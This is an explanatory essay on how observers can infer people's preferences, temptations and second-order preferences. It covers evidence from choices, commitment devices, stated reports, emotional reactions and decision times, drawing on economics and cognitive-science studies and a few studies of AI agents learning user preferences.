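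In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier trips, weren't told that the agent was well informed, and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for a version of Alice's route and 40 for a version of Beth's. One wrote of Alice's route that "the temptation was too much to fight". But temptation was a less common explanation than false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer donut shop, or plain preferences, such as liking the further one better. The model also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation produces the routes only within a narrow range of utilities. People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, although there were only four categories, including "other".

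In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the two donut trips and the cafe trip and judged which place the agent preferred. The cafe got 54% of the answers, and the model gave it a probability of 0.59. The paper reports a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, though the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. Both ranges include an even split. The two figures also measure different things, because the share of people who chose the cafe doesn't show how confident each person was. The result still counts against the idea that people treat the most frequent choice as the favourite, because nearly everyone would then have answered "donuts".

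### When the failure is a mistake

People also fail to get what they want when they don't think ahead. Someone might lock herself out of her house, for example, without having given in to any temptation.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who plans only part of the way to a goal. She searches possible next steps until she uses up a limited budget of effort, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. The budget varies at random, but very short and very long searches are unlikely. An observer infers her goal and her partial plans together.

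The researchers tested this with a maze in which an agent wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that doesn't plan far ahead may use its only key on the first door and then get stuck at the second. In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals on ten routes, six of which were inefficient or failed. The model's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a model in which the agent plans well but makes random slips.

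*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. An agent may do something it didn't intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, or it may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when it wants "pear". In one failed route through the maze, the agent wasted a key on a door leading towards the red gem. People concluded at once that the agent wanted the red gem, even though it was now out of reach. The model that allowed only for random slips shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach.

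The full model correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people in the maze and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the spelling task. But simpler models did slightly better on the maze routes with unintended moves, and random slips were enough to explain short-lived planning mistakes in the spelling task. People also seem to make these inferences without always noticing the mistake. When the researchers asked afterwards, participants had spotted 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in the spelling task.

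These models give an observer interested in temptation a rival explanation. The agent stuck behind the door never preferred being stuck, whereas Alice did prefer the donut when she was standing outside the shop. She also wrongly predicted what she would do there, but correcting that mistake wouldn't stop her from liking donuts. Beth made no such mistake and still had to go the long way round.

### How much later work can recover

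Skalse and Abate asked how much an observer could learn from unlimited observations of someone who discounts hyperbolically. They assumed the observer already knew the person's discount function and whether the person was naive, sophisticated or resolute. They proved that even then, the person's behaviour in a given setting generally leaves the observer too uncertain about the person's utilities to work out what the person would do without the bias.

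In the gym example, the naive agent dislikes exercise at −16 and gains 30 from it later. Suppose another naive agent enjoys owning a membership, at +1, mildly dislikes exercise, at −1, and gets nothing from it afterwards. Before buying, she too values buying at 1, since she expects to go straight home. At the gym, she too values exercising at −1. The two agents therefore behave identically, even when their choices are noisy. Yet without discounting, the first should exercise and the second shouldn't. An observer can't tell which is which unless he has prior knowledge about exercise or sees them in another setting. A more general proof shows that nobody can separate biases from preferences without making assumptions about one or the other.

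Economists have met a related problem with a simpler form of discounting. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) use a factor β for bias towards the present and a factor δ for ordinary impatience. A reward counts for βδ of its value if it is one period away and βδ² if it is two periods away. If one person has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95, and another has the reverse, both value a reward one period away at 0.665 of its full value. The first person is much more prone to abandoning her plans, while the second is mostly just impatient, but their valuations differ only over longer delays. Abbring and colleagues find that typical data on choices give good estimates of the product βδ but poor estimates of each factor. They suggest looking instead at whether people are willing to restrict their own future options.

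Even a clear reversal may not come from temptation. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people may also discount delayed rewards because they are uncertain about what will happen in the meantime. Someone who takes $100 today may doubt that the $110 will arrive.

Researchers have since applied the joint approach to artificial agents. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how language models play strategic games by combining a utility function with ways the models' choices can depart from it. Preferences measured in separate elicitation tasks didn't consistently explain how the models played.

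### Why this is not yet a second-order preference

In the model of Evans and colleagues, a high probability that Alice prefers the cafe means that the cafe probably has the higher utility before discounting. She ranks the two places roughly this way from far away, but reverses the ranking outside the donut shop. Both rankings are about lunch, so both are first-order preferences. None of the five unknowns represents what she thinks of her own liking for donuts. The smoker at the start of their paper regrets smoking, but the model has no variable for regret.

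Two people could have the same conflict between their earlier and later preferences but opposite attitudes to it. Two women might each sign up on Sunday night for a run at seven the next morning, then stay in bed. One is ashamed of how much she likes sleeping in, while the other thinks lie-ins are among the best things in life and wishes she didn't get so keen on self-improvement on Sunday nights. Their choices are identical, so an observer using the discounting model would reach the same conclusion about both.

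A person can also have a second-order preference without any conflict over time. A man who orders his cigarettes a month in advance, and would choose to smoke however far ahead he had to decide, may still wish he didn't want to. His choices never reverse, so the observer would find no sign of temptation.

Beth can act to stop her later self from getting a donut without having a second-order desire. She needs only a desire for the cafe and an accurate forecast of what she would otherwise do, much as a driver avoids a street where she usually gets stuck behind a bus. As in Mele's example of the dieter and the cake, a conflict between two first-order desires can explain what she does.

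To infer a second-order preference, the observer also has to estimate whether the person would rather have the ranking she holds from a distance or the one she holds up close, or doesn't mind which. In Jeffrey's notation, he needs a probability for (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A) as well as for S ≻ A. He also needs to know how a person who rejects her craving would act, speak or feel differently from one who doesn't mind it. Without that, he can't update his prior, like the observer whose colleague smoked in the rain.

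Researchers would also need a different test, because the participants in these experiments were onlookers judging an imaginary agent, who couldn't be asked about her own preferences. *Inferring Human Values*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a research grant to Evans, includes a plan to compare the algorithms' inferences with people's own judgements about their preferences. The 2016 paper doesn't make that comparison, but it lists finding an alternative to onlookers' judgements as a priority for further work.

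## What commitments reveal about what people want to want

A smoker who rejects her craving might pay to put cigarettes out of reach. People often do similar things, such as keeping biscuits out of the house, asking casinos to refuse them entry, or installing apps that block the websites they waste time on. Economists call such acts commitments, and they use the word "menu" for the set of options from which a person will later choose.

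A commitment can reveal preferences that choices from a menu hide. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, describe someone who struggles to control how many calories she eats. At the table she picks the high-calorie meal, just as someone who simply enjoys such meals would, but unlike that person, she avoids menus that include them. Choices from a menu can also hide effort. Two people may both order salad, even though only one of them had to resist the cake.

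In standard economic theory, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it. If someone would choose salad over cake, taking the cake away makes no difference to her, and if she would choose the cake, taking it away makes her worse off. Either way, she wouldn't pay to have it removed. Explaining why some people do pay requires a theory in which an extra option can do harm.

### Salad and cake

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain this with two rankings. In their model, a person picks a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. Her commitment ranking, u, is how she ranks the meals when she chooses in advance and nothing else will be on offer. Her temptation ranking, v, is how strongly each meal pulls at lunchtime. The value of menu A to her is

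U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be anything on the menu. The first maximum picks out the meal she will eat, which is the best compromise between the two rankings. The second picks out the most tempting meal. If she eats something less tempting, the difference in v is her cost of self-control. So a menu is worth the u of what she eats, minus what it costs her to resist the rest.

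Suppose salad has a u of 10 and a v of 2, and cake has a u of 4. The table shows what each menu is worth if cake has a v of 7 and if it has a v of 9.

| Menu | Cake has v = 7 | Cake has v = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {salad} | 10 | 10 |
| {salad, cake} | 12 − 7 = 5, and she eats the salad | 13 − 9 = 4, and she eats the cake |
| {cake} | 4 | 4 |

When the cake's v is 7, resisting it subtracts 7 − 2 = 5 from the salad's 10, leaving her with 5. Eating the cake would give her only 4, so she resists, but she would have been better off if nobody had offered her the cake. When the cake's v is 9, resisting would subtract 7 and leave her with 3, so she gives in and gets 4. Removing the cake would gain her 5 in the first case and 6 in the second, so she has nearly as much reason to commit when she can resist as when she can't.

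Adding an option can also raise a menu's value. Suppose the café adds yoghurt, with a u of 8 and a v of 5, to the menu with salad and the less tempting cake. She now eats the yoghurt, and the menu's value rises from 5 to 6, because yoghurt is easier to choose than salad when cake is on the menu. If the café had added yoghurt to a menu with only salad, the value would have fallen from 10 to 8.

An observer can work out both rankings from the person's choices between menus. The u of a meal is the value of a menu that offers only that meal. To compare how tempting two things are, the observer can swap one for the other on a menu with a salad that the person would eat in either case. If replacing the cake with a biscuit raises the menu's value from 5 to 7, the biscuit's v is lower by 2. Gul and Pesendorfer let the person choose between menus of lotteries, so the observer can measure such differences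 as well as rank the menus.

In the hyperbolic discounting account of temptation, Beth would have had no reason to take the long way round if she had expected to walk past the donut shop without going in, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's diner may pay to avoid cake that she is sure she would refuse. The diner's preferences also stay the same between morning and lunchtime, so taking away the cake clearly makes her better off. If her tastes changed instead, taking it away would help her morning self but harm her lunchtime self, and it would be unclear whether she was better off overall. The two accounts predict the same behaviour only in the extreme case where self-control is so hard that she always gives in.

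Their main assumption, Set Betweenness, is that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes the combined menu no more than A and no less than B. This excludes some familiar preferences. Someone unsure what she will feel like eating may prefer {salad, cake} to either item alone. Someone else may rank {salad, cake} below even {cake}, because she would feel guilty about eating cake when she could have had salad.

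### The story that people asked not to be offered

People who want to commit even though they would resist temptation are hard to identify, because once they get the commitment they asked for, they never face the temptation. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, solved this problem with a laboratory experiment at New York University.

Each participant first wrote down something incredible or strange that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope in front of everyone and looked surprised. The participants then learned that, for up to an hour, they would have to watch a four-digit number that changed every second and type in the latest number whenever a prompt appeared. There would be five prompts, and each correct answer would earn $2. They might also get the chance to read the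 winning story during the task, but reading it would cost them the payment for one prompt.

The 120 participants first ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. They also said whether they would give up a little money (at most 50 cents) or do extra work (at most ten minutes) to get a menu they had ranked higher. A random draw then assigned the menus. Half the time it gave a participant the free choice regardless of their ranking, and otherwise it favoured the menus they had ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore observe what people did when they got the free choice despite having ranked another menu above it.

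The table's first column of figures uses only the rankings. The second also uses the offers to pay, so someone who would pay nothing to swap one menu for another counts as indifferent between them. The remaining participants gave other rankings or had no preference.

| Ranking, from best to worst | What it suggests | By ranking | After offers to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No story, free choice, story | Tempted, but expects to resist | 35.8% | 23.3% |
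| No story, then the other two equally | Tempted, and expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No story and free choice equally, then story | Not tempted | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Free choice first | Wants to keep options open | 34% | 17% |
| No story, story, free choice | Would feel guilty about giving in | 6.7% | 8.3% |

Roughly a quarter to a third of the participants ranked the menus the way Gul and Pesendorfer's diner ranks hers when the cake's v is 7. Toussaert calls them self-control types. By the rankings alone there were 43 of them, and the draw gave 27 of these a free choice. Only one of the 27 read the story, compared with 15 of the 60 other people who had the choice.

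The same ranking could also come from someone who feels no strain in resisting cake but expects to give in five times out of six. That person would also value {salad, cake} at 5, since 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 4 = 5. To check for this, Toussaert asked participants to guess whether someone with their ranking would read the story. Of the 43 self-control types, 42 guessed that the person wouldn't. Self-control types who were curious about the story also offered to pay more to avoid having the choice, an average of 20 cents compared with 7 cents for the others. Those who were less sure they would resist did not offer more.

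There is weaker evidence that resisting the story took effort. Among participants without access to it, 52% answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those who could choose whether to read it. But people who preferred no access were more likely to be given no access, and they tended to do better anyway. Once Toussaert allowed for this, the difference was only marginally significant.

Some participants may have been protecting their earnings. A person who saw a 7% chance of reading the story and losing $2 would pay 14 cents to rule it out, which is what the self-control types offered on average. Toussaert found almost no relationship between what each person stood to lose and what they offered, though the sample was too small to exclude a strong one. The experiment also took less than two hours, in a room with little else to do, so participants had far fewer chances to be wrong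 about themselves than someone trying to stay off cigarettes for a year.

### When refusing to commit is also a temptation

Many people who seem to need a commitment don't take one. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by the economist Marco Casari with choices much like the earlier one between $100 now and $110 later. About 65% of participants reversed their choice as the payments came closer. Of these, 61.5% committed to the larger payment when commitment was free, and 17.9% when it cost them $2. In a field experiment, 28.8% of customers accepted a savings account that paid the same interest rate as an ordinary account but locked their money away until they reached a target or a date.

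Some of those who decline may not foresee the problem. An experiment by Le Yaouanq found that many people were at least partly naive about their own temptations. Noor (2010), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, offers an explanation that applies even to people with perfect foresight. If cake is tempting, a menu with cake on it may be tempting too, so choosing a menu without cake may take self-control. If someone gives in and picks {salad, cake}, an observer using Gul and Pesendorfer's method would wrongly conclude that cake doesn't tempt her, and perhaps even that she thinks it the better choice.

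In one version of Noor's model, a menu's appeal is its value in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula plus the v of its most tempting item, and that v counts for less the further away the meal is. Suppose the most tempting item is the cake with a v of 9, and each day of delay reduces the amount its v adds by a tenth.

| Menu | For tomorrow's lunch | For lunch the day after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {salad} | 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 | 10 + 0.81 × 2 = 11.6 |
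| {salad, cake} | 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.1 | 4 + 0.81 × 9 = 11.3 |

She won't book a salad-only restaurant for tomorrow, but she will book one for the day after. When tomorrow comes, that lunch will be only a day away, and if she can still change the booking, she will. She may go on like this indefinitely, booking salad two days ahead and changing the booking the next day.

Noor's remedy is to look at choices with distant consequences. As the meal moves further into the future, the temptation term shrinks towards zero, and the diner's choices come to reflect a ranking in which salad scores 10 and cake scores 4. Noor calls this ranking her normative preference, her own view of what she should choose, and infers temptation from the gap between that preference and what she does. He compares the method to asking a friend who smokes how he would feel about his children smoking.

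The method works only if distance changes nothing else. Noor points out that people who expect their tastes to change will allow for that when choosing for the distant future. Someone who plans to be training for a marathon next spring may order pasta for April because she will need it then. The method also assumes that people endorse what they choose from a distance, and some don't. One of the women who stayed in bed on Monday wished she didn't get so keen on self-improvement on Sunday nights. Her choices for a Monday months away would favour running, so anyone using Noor's method would mistake that preference for her considered view.

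### Caring about the act of choosing

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, u and v both rank meals, but neither ranks one set of preferences above another. *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences* (Nehring, 2006) goes further and ties self-control to people's preferences about their own preferences.

Ji builds a model around such preferences. In the basic version, a person doesn't care at all what she gets. She cares only about what she chooses and what she gives up for it. If she chooses x from menu A, the value of that act is

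V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v is her ideal ranking, the one she thinks she should have, and no longer measures temptation. She judges her choice against the reference option, r(A), which is an item on the menu. A positive value represents something like pride, and a negative one something like guilt. If the menu has only one option, the value is zero, because taking it expresses no preference.

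One of Ji's examples is an alcoholic who thinks he should prefer coffee to beer. Suppose his v is 10 for coffee and 4 for beer. If he judges himself against the worst thing he could have chosen, choosing coffee is worth 6 and beer 0. He can then feel proud but not guilty, so he has a reason to want beer on the menu so that he can turn it down. If he judges himself against the best thing he could have chosen, coffee is worth 0 and beer −6. He can then feel guilty but not proud, so he is safer with no choice.

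Gul and Pesendorfer's diner never gains from having an option she doesn't choose, whereas Ji's alcoholic may gain from having a beer to refuse. Ji adds that the alcoholic may even be better off without his best option. If he could spend the evening with a niece he adores, he would choose that over either drink, but the choice would be so obvious that he would take no pride in it.

Ji extends the model to people who also care about outcomes. When such a person judges herself against the best option, the formula for the value of a menu has the same form as Gul and Pesendorfer's but can mean something different. Suppose someone sees a charity collector ahead. Keeping her money has a u of 10 and a v of 2, and giving it away has a u of 4 and a v of 7. These are the numbers for salad and cake, so she would cross the road to avoid being asked, and if she couldn't, she would keep her money and feel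 worse for it. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading of v, giving tempts her and she crosses to avoid the temptation. On Ji's, she thinks she should want to give, and she crosses to avoid the guilt of refusing. Ji cites experiments in which people avoided opportunities to be generous. An observer who assumed that people always commit to what they endorse would get this person's second-order preference backwards.

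If the menu never changes, the reference option never changes either, and Ji shows that a second-order preference of this kind then looks just like a first-order one. An observer who sees the alcoholic choose coffee over beer every night can't tell whether he likes the coffee or likes being someone who chooses it.

Ji therefore suggests studying how people choose other people. Suppose an investor wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when the alternative was $30. The second ended up with more, but the investor should prefer the first, whose choice showed a preference for more money. When she ranks the candidates, she is ranking their preferences by how much she wants them in a partner, but she may want different ones for herself.

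### Foresight or a second-order preference

A commitment, like Beth's detour, may show only foresight. A man who is content to be a smoker may give his cigarettes to a friend because he mustn't smoke before an operation, and want them back afterwards.

Toussaert's self-control types are harder to explain this way, because they expected to resist. But a person can want to avoid the strain of resisting without objecting to the desire that causes it. Someone trying to work may ask a neighbour to turn the music down, even though she is sure she could concentrate through it and has no wish to stop liking music.

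A commitment can suggest the opposite of a person's second-order preference. Frankfurt's physician wants to crave a drug but not to take it. An observer who saw only that he kept the drug in a locked cabinet would probably conclude that he wanted to be free of the craving.

How much an observer can learn from a commitment therefore depends on how often people without the second-order preference would make the same one. Suppose she thinks a colleague is equally likely to be a willing or an unwilling smoker. If 30% of unwilling smokers and 5% of willing ones would hand their cigarettes to a friend in a given month, seeing him do it raises the probability that he is unwilling from 50% to 86%. If she learns that he has an operation the next day, and thinks 25% of willing smokers would do the same in his position, the probability rises only to 55%. If there is no operation and he hands nothing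 over all month, the probability falls from 50% to 42%. The drop is small because most unwilling smokers would also keep their cigarettes, out of naivety, temptation or a preference for having the packet there and refusing it.

A better test would separate removing the option from removing the desire. Suppose a smoker could pay for a lock that keeps her from her cigarettes, or for a course that removes her craving but leaves the cigarettes within reach. If all she wants is not to smoke, and both would work equally well, she has no reason to pay more for the course. If she does pay more, she probably wants to be rid of the craving itself. The physician would buy the lock and turn down the course. The observer would still have to rule out more ordinary reasons for preferring the course, such as that it would also keep her from smoking at the pub, where the lock wouldn't help.

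## What statements, emotions and hesitation add to choices

The simplest way to find out why a smoker paid for the course would be to ask her. She can state a second-order preference, and an observer can ask follow-up questions. If she says "I wish I didn't want to smoke", he can ask whether she would still want to lose the craving if she knew she would never act on it. If she says yes, she minds the craving itself, not just the smoking.

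But people sometimes say what their listeners want to hear. Suppose that 90% of unwilling smokers and 60% of willing ones would tell their doctor that they wish they didn't want cigarettes. If the doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to be either, hearing this raises the probability that she is unwilling from 50% to only 60%. On an anonymous form, where perhaps 80% of unwilling smokers and 10% of willing ones would say it, the same statement raises the probability to 89%. If she tells the doctor that she is happy to be a smoker, the probability that she is willing rises to 80%, because few unwilling smokers would say so to a doctor.

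People can also be sincere but wrong about what they want. Researchers usually test this by comparing what people say with what they choose, so the results are mostly about reports of first-order preferences.

### Instructions and examples

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what one wants. They had 267 US adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed payment or a chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one agent a participant's first 13 choices and another that participant's instructions. Both agents ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.5.

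The agent given example choices predicted 74% of the participant's new choices, and the agent given instructions predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the participant predicted 65%. Two example choices were enough for the first agent to match the second, provided they weren't between an obviously better lottery and a worse one.

Written instructions could have conveyed as much as the choices did. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent that followed them got 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the participants' averaged 239, so participants may have left out things they could have said. They were also not reliably better than chance at telling which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better agent to act for them.

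Ellis and Huang treat a person's later choices as the right answer. If someone wrote "don't let me chase long shots" and then chased them, Ellis and Huang would count her instructions as a failure, even if those instructions expressed what she wanted to want. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when she is biased towards the present or wants to look good, and leave those cases for later research. Language models differ in how much they rely on instructions or choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, a Claude agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time, and an agent running on GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

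### Giving the wrong reason

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied whether people know why they want something. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each compared 15 pairs of imaginary emails and picked the one in each pair they would rather have an AI system draft. The 16 emails differed in how urgent they were, how much effort a reply would take, how important the sender was, and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered.

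Effort correlated at 0.60 with how strongly people wanted help, while urgency's correlation was about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06. A rule that weighted the factors by participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Effort ranked a close second, at 2.18. The behavioural weights also had an advantage, since they came from the participants' own comparisons. And urgency may have mattered in a way that the overall correlation hides. People seemed keener to get help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was new, although this pattern was not statistically significant. If urgency makes people keener to delegate some emails and more reluctant to delegate others,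 the two effects could be large and still cancel out in the overall correlation.

### Abstract priorities

How well people's words match their choices also depends on how researchers measure what people say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated how much seven qualities of an AI system's answers mattered to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held several conversations in which up to four language models answered each opening message. Participants scored every answer, giving 29,347 rated responses.

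The researchers tested whether people who cared more about a quality also scored answers higher for having it. They first measured the qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign that an answer was informative. On this measure, people's priorities had no detectable connection, on average, with the scores they gave. The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. On this second measure, people did favour models that were strong on the qualities they had said mattered. The connection disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, so the stated priorities did contain some information about what people rewarded. The second measure may also have worked better because it averaged the views of many people.

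Length, which the survey hadn't covered, had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points more out of 100, other things being equal. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later on, but people's relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length.

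Even so, these requests improved predictions of which of two answers a person would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. The researchers' rules for spotting requests found only about a fifth of them, so a method that finds more might improve predictions further. Chen and colleagues got a larger improvement, 1.11 points, from a better model of what people in general prefer.

### When people do know

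People can be much more accurate than this. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

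About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. Other participants saw all of a person's choices and could earn money for describing her weights accurately, but they still described them less accurately than she did, so people were not simply working out their preferences by remembering what they had chosen. In *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett similarly found that 71 people's reports of how much they wanted to benefit themselves or a charity tracked estimates from their choices.

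The tasks differed in ways that could explain some of the disagreement. Morris and colleagues listed the same nine attributes in every choice and then asked about them. The emails gave only indirect signs of how urgent or laborious they were, and the people rating AI answers had stated their priorities before they saw any answers. An observer should probably trust a statement about a specific choice, such as "I took the flat with the bigger kitchen", more than a general statement of priorities, such as "I value quality".

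### Why words and choices disagree

Suppose a smoker says she would rather not want cigarettes, but smokes every evening. She may not know how much she smokes or why, or she may be saying what she thinks sounds respectable. She may also have a second-order preference that she fails to live up to. In that case, her words are accurate evidence of what she wants to want, and her choices are accurate evidence of what she wants.

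The observer can tell these explanations apart by asking her to predict her own behaviour, letting her answer anonymously, and showing her a record of what she smoked. The table shows what he should expect if only one explanation is true.

| | Private forecast for next week | Anonymous answer | Reaction to the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She doesn't know her own habits | Too few cigarettes | The same as in public | Surprised, and may change what she says |
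| She wants to look good | About right | She is content to smoke | Not surprised, perhaps embarrassed that he has seen it |
| She wishes she didn't want to smoke | About right | The same as in public | Not surprised, and still wishes it |

A poor forecast doesn't rule out a second-order preference. Alice, who set out for the cafe and stopped for a donut, would have made a bad forecast, but she might also have wished she didn't like donuts. If the smoker is deceiving herself, anonymity won't help, and the observer needs evidence from choices that require a sacrifice, such as whether she pays for the course. He should also check that he has measured the right thing, since Chen and colleagues found a gap with one measure and a much smaller gap with another.

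In Lai and colleagues' study, participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but 66% of them mentioned it when looking back. The researchers think participants named urgency partly because it sounds more professional than avoiding effort, and partly because stressful emails are easier to remember. Both could produce that rise, but so could a second-order preference, if some participants wanted to be people who ask for help only when they are short of time. The researchers didn't ask which factors participants thought should influence them, so the results can't rule out this third explanation.

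### What feelings reveal

An emotional reaction shows how an outcome compares with what someone wanted and expected. If a woman opens a lunchbox and beams, she probably likes what is inside, and if she also looks startled, she probably expected something else. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2018) tested whether people reason this way by varying whether a character had wanted, expected or caused an outcome. Participants could infer what she had wanted from her reactions, but found it harder to infer what she had believed. They inferred her beliefs better when they saw her react to the outcome she had expected as well as the one she got. A model that applied Bayes' rule to emotions and actions together closely matched their judgements.

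These inferences are about beliefs and first-order preferences, but the same reasoning could extend to second-order preferences. The two women who signed up for a run and stayed in bed made the same choices, but someone who saw them at breakfast could probably tell which was ashamed. If someone feels guilt or regret about getting what she wanted, that is evidence that she doesn't endorse wanting it, because she would have less reason to feel bad if she endorsed it.

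The observer still has to work out what the feeling is about. A smoker who coughs all night may regret the cigarette without objecting to her craving. The woman who stayed in bed may be ashamed because she left a friend waiting in the park. The smoker's feelings on a day when she craves a cigarette but doesn't smoke would help the observer tell what she objects to. If she only regrets the effects of smoking, she has nothing to regret that day, but if she rejects the craving, she may still be unhappy about having it.

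Guilt can also outlast the belief behind it. Someone whose parents taught her that dancing was sinful may feel a twinge of guilt whenever she dances, though she thinks it silly, is glad that she loves dancing, and wishes the guilt would go away. And showing no guilt doesn't mean that a person approves of what she wants. An unwilling addict may feel very little after his thousandth failure, or may have learned to hide what he feels.

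### How long a choice takes

People often interpret hesitation as a sign of mixed feelings. *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a friend who instantly picks a film over hiking, but thinks for a while before picking a film over a museum. She chose the film both times, but her hesitation suggests that she likes museums more than hiking.

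Their explanation uses the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. Evidence x starts at zero and changes over time according to

dx = β(u(a) − u(b)) dt + σ dW

Here u(a) and u(b) are the utilities of the two options, β is how sensitive the person is to the difference, and σ dW is random noise. She picks option a when x rises to a threshold θ, and option b when it falls to −θ. A strong preference pushes x towards a threshold quickly. With a higher threshold, she waits for more evidence, so she decides more slowly but makes fewer mistakes.

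This example uses invented numbers, with β and σ both set to 1.

| Difference in utility | Threshold | Average time | Chance of choosing the better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.7 | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 4.0 | Neither is better |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | Over 99.9% |

The probabilities in the last column follow the softmax rule, with α equal to twice the threshold. The model therefore predicts the same choices as the earlier account, and also predicts how long people take to make them. But a careful person with a clear preference can take as long, on average, as a less careful person who has no preference, so an observer who sees only a slow choice can't tell which kind of person made it.

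Gates and colleagues showed people videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between items in two bowls. The 415 participants rated the person's preference nearly 3 points weaker on a 50-point scale for each extra second the choice took. About one in ten ignored the time. In a second experiment, 478 people saw someone choose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, and predicted a choice between B and C. As the model predicts, they thought C was slightly more likely, with an average of 58 on a scale where 50 meant both were equally likely. When the earlier choices were enough to determine the answer without the times, their predictions averaged about 74.

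In three further experiments, participants were told that the person was either cautious or careless. They inferred a stronger preference from a cautious person's choice than from a careless person's, and from a quick choice than from a slow one. The model also predicts that speed should matter more when the person is cautious. This effect was weak in one experiment and not statistically detectable in the other two. In two of the three experiments, many participants misremembered or disbelieved the description. One of these two used videos in which the person always looked attentive, which may explain the problem there, but not in the other, which showed only an exchange of text messages.

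An observer can learn about someone's preferences from how long they take to choose, even without seeing the choice. Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others* describes an experiment in which people who saw only the options and the decision times learned how someone liked to divide money, though they did best when they also saw the decisions.

People also draw moral conclusions from hesitation, but it is weak evidence of a second-order preference. In the drift diffusion model, a long pause means that two options are close in value or that the person is careful, and neither implies that she disapproves of what she wants. For example, when the cake's pull is 7, Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has lunchtime scores of 12 for salad and 11 for cake, so she should choose slowly, although in advance she ranks salad far higher. Someone who feels no temptation and likes salad only slightly more than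 cake could have the same scores and the same pause. If an observer timed them ordering lunch a week ahead, the diner should choose quickly and the other person should be as slow as before. That would reveal temptation, but not whether the diner minds liking cake. And a smoker who gave up resisting years ago may light a cigarette without pausing and still wish she didn't want it.

### What someone is doing while she pauses

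Someone who hesitates may be weighing up her options, but she may also be remembering something, working out a problem or daydreaming. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues propose that observers tell these apart by assuming that people use mental effort sensibly. An observer estimates how much thinking a problem needs and how long that thinking would probably take, then uses Bayes' rule to compare explanations of the pause. Thirty seconds on a simple sum suggests that the person's mind wandered, while thirty seconds on a very hard one suggests that she is skilled or already knew the answer.

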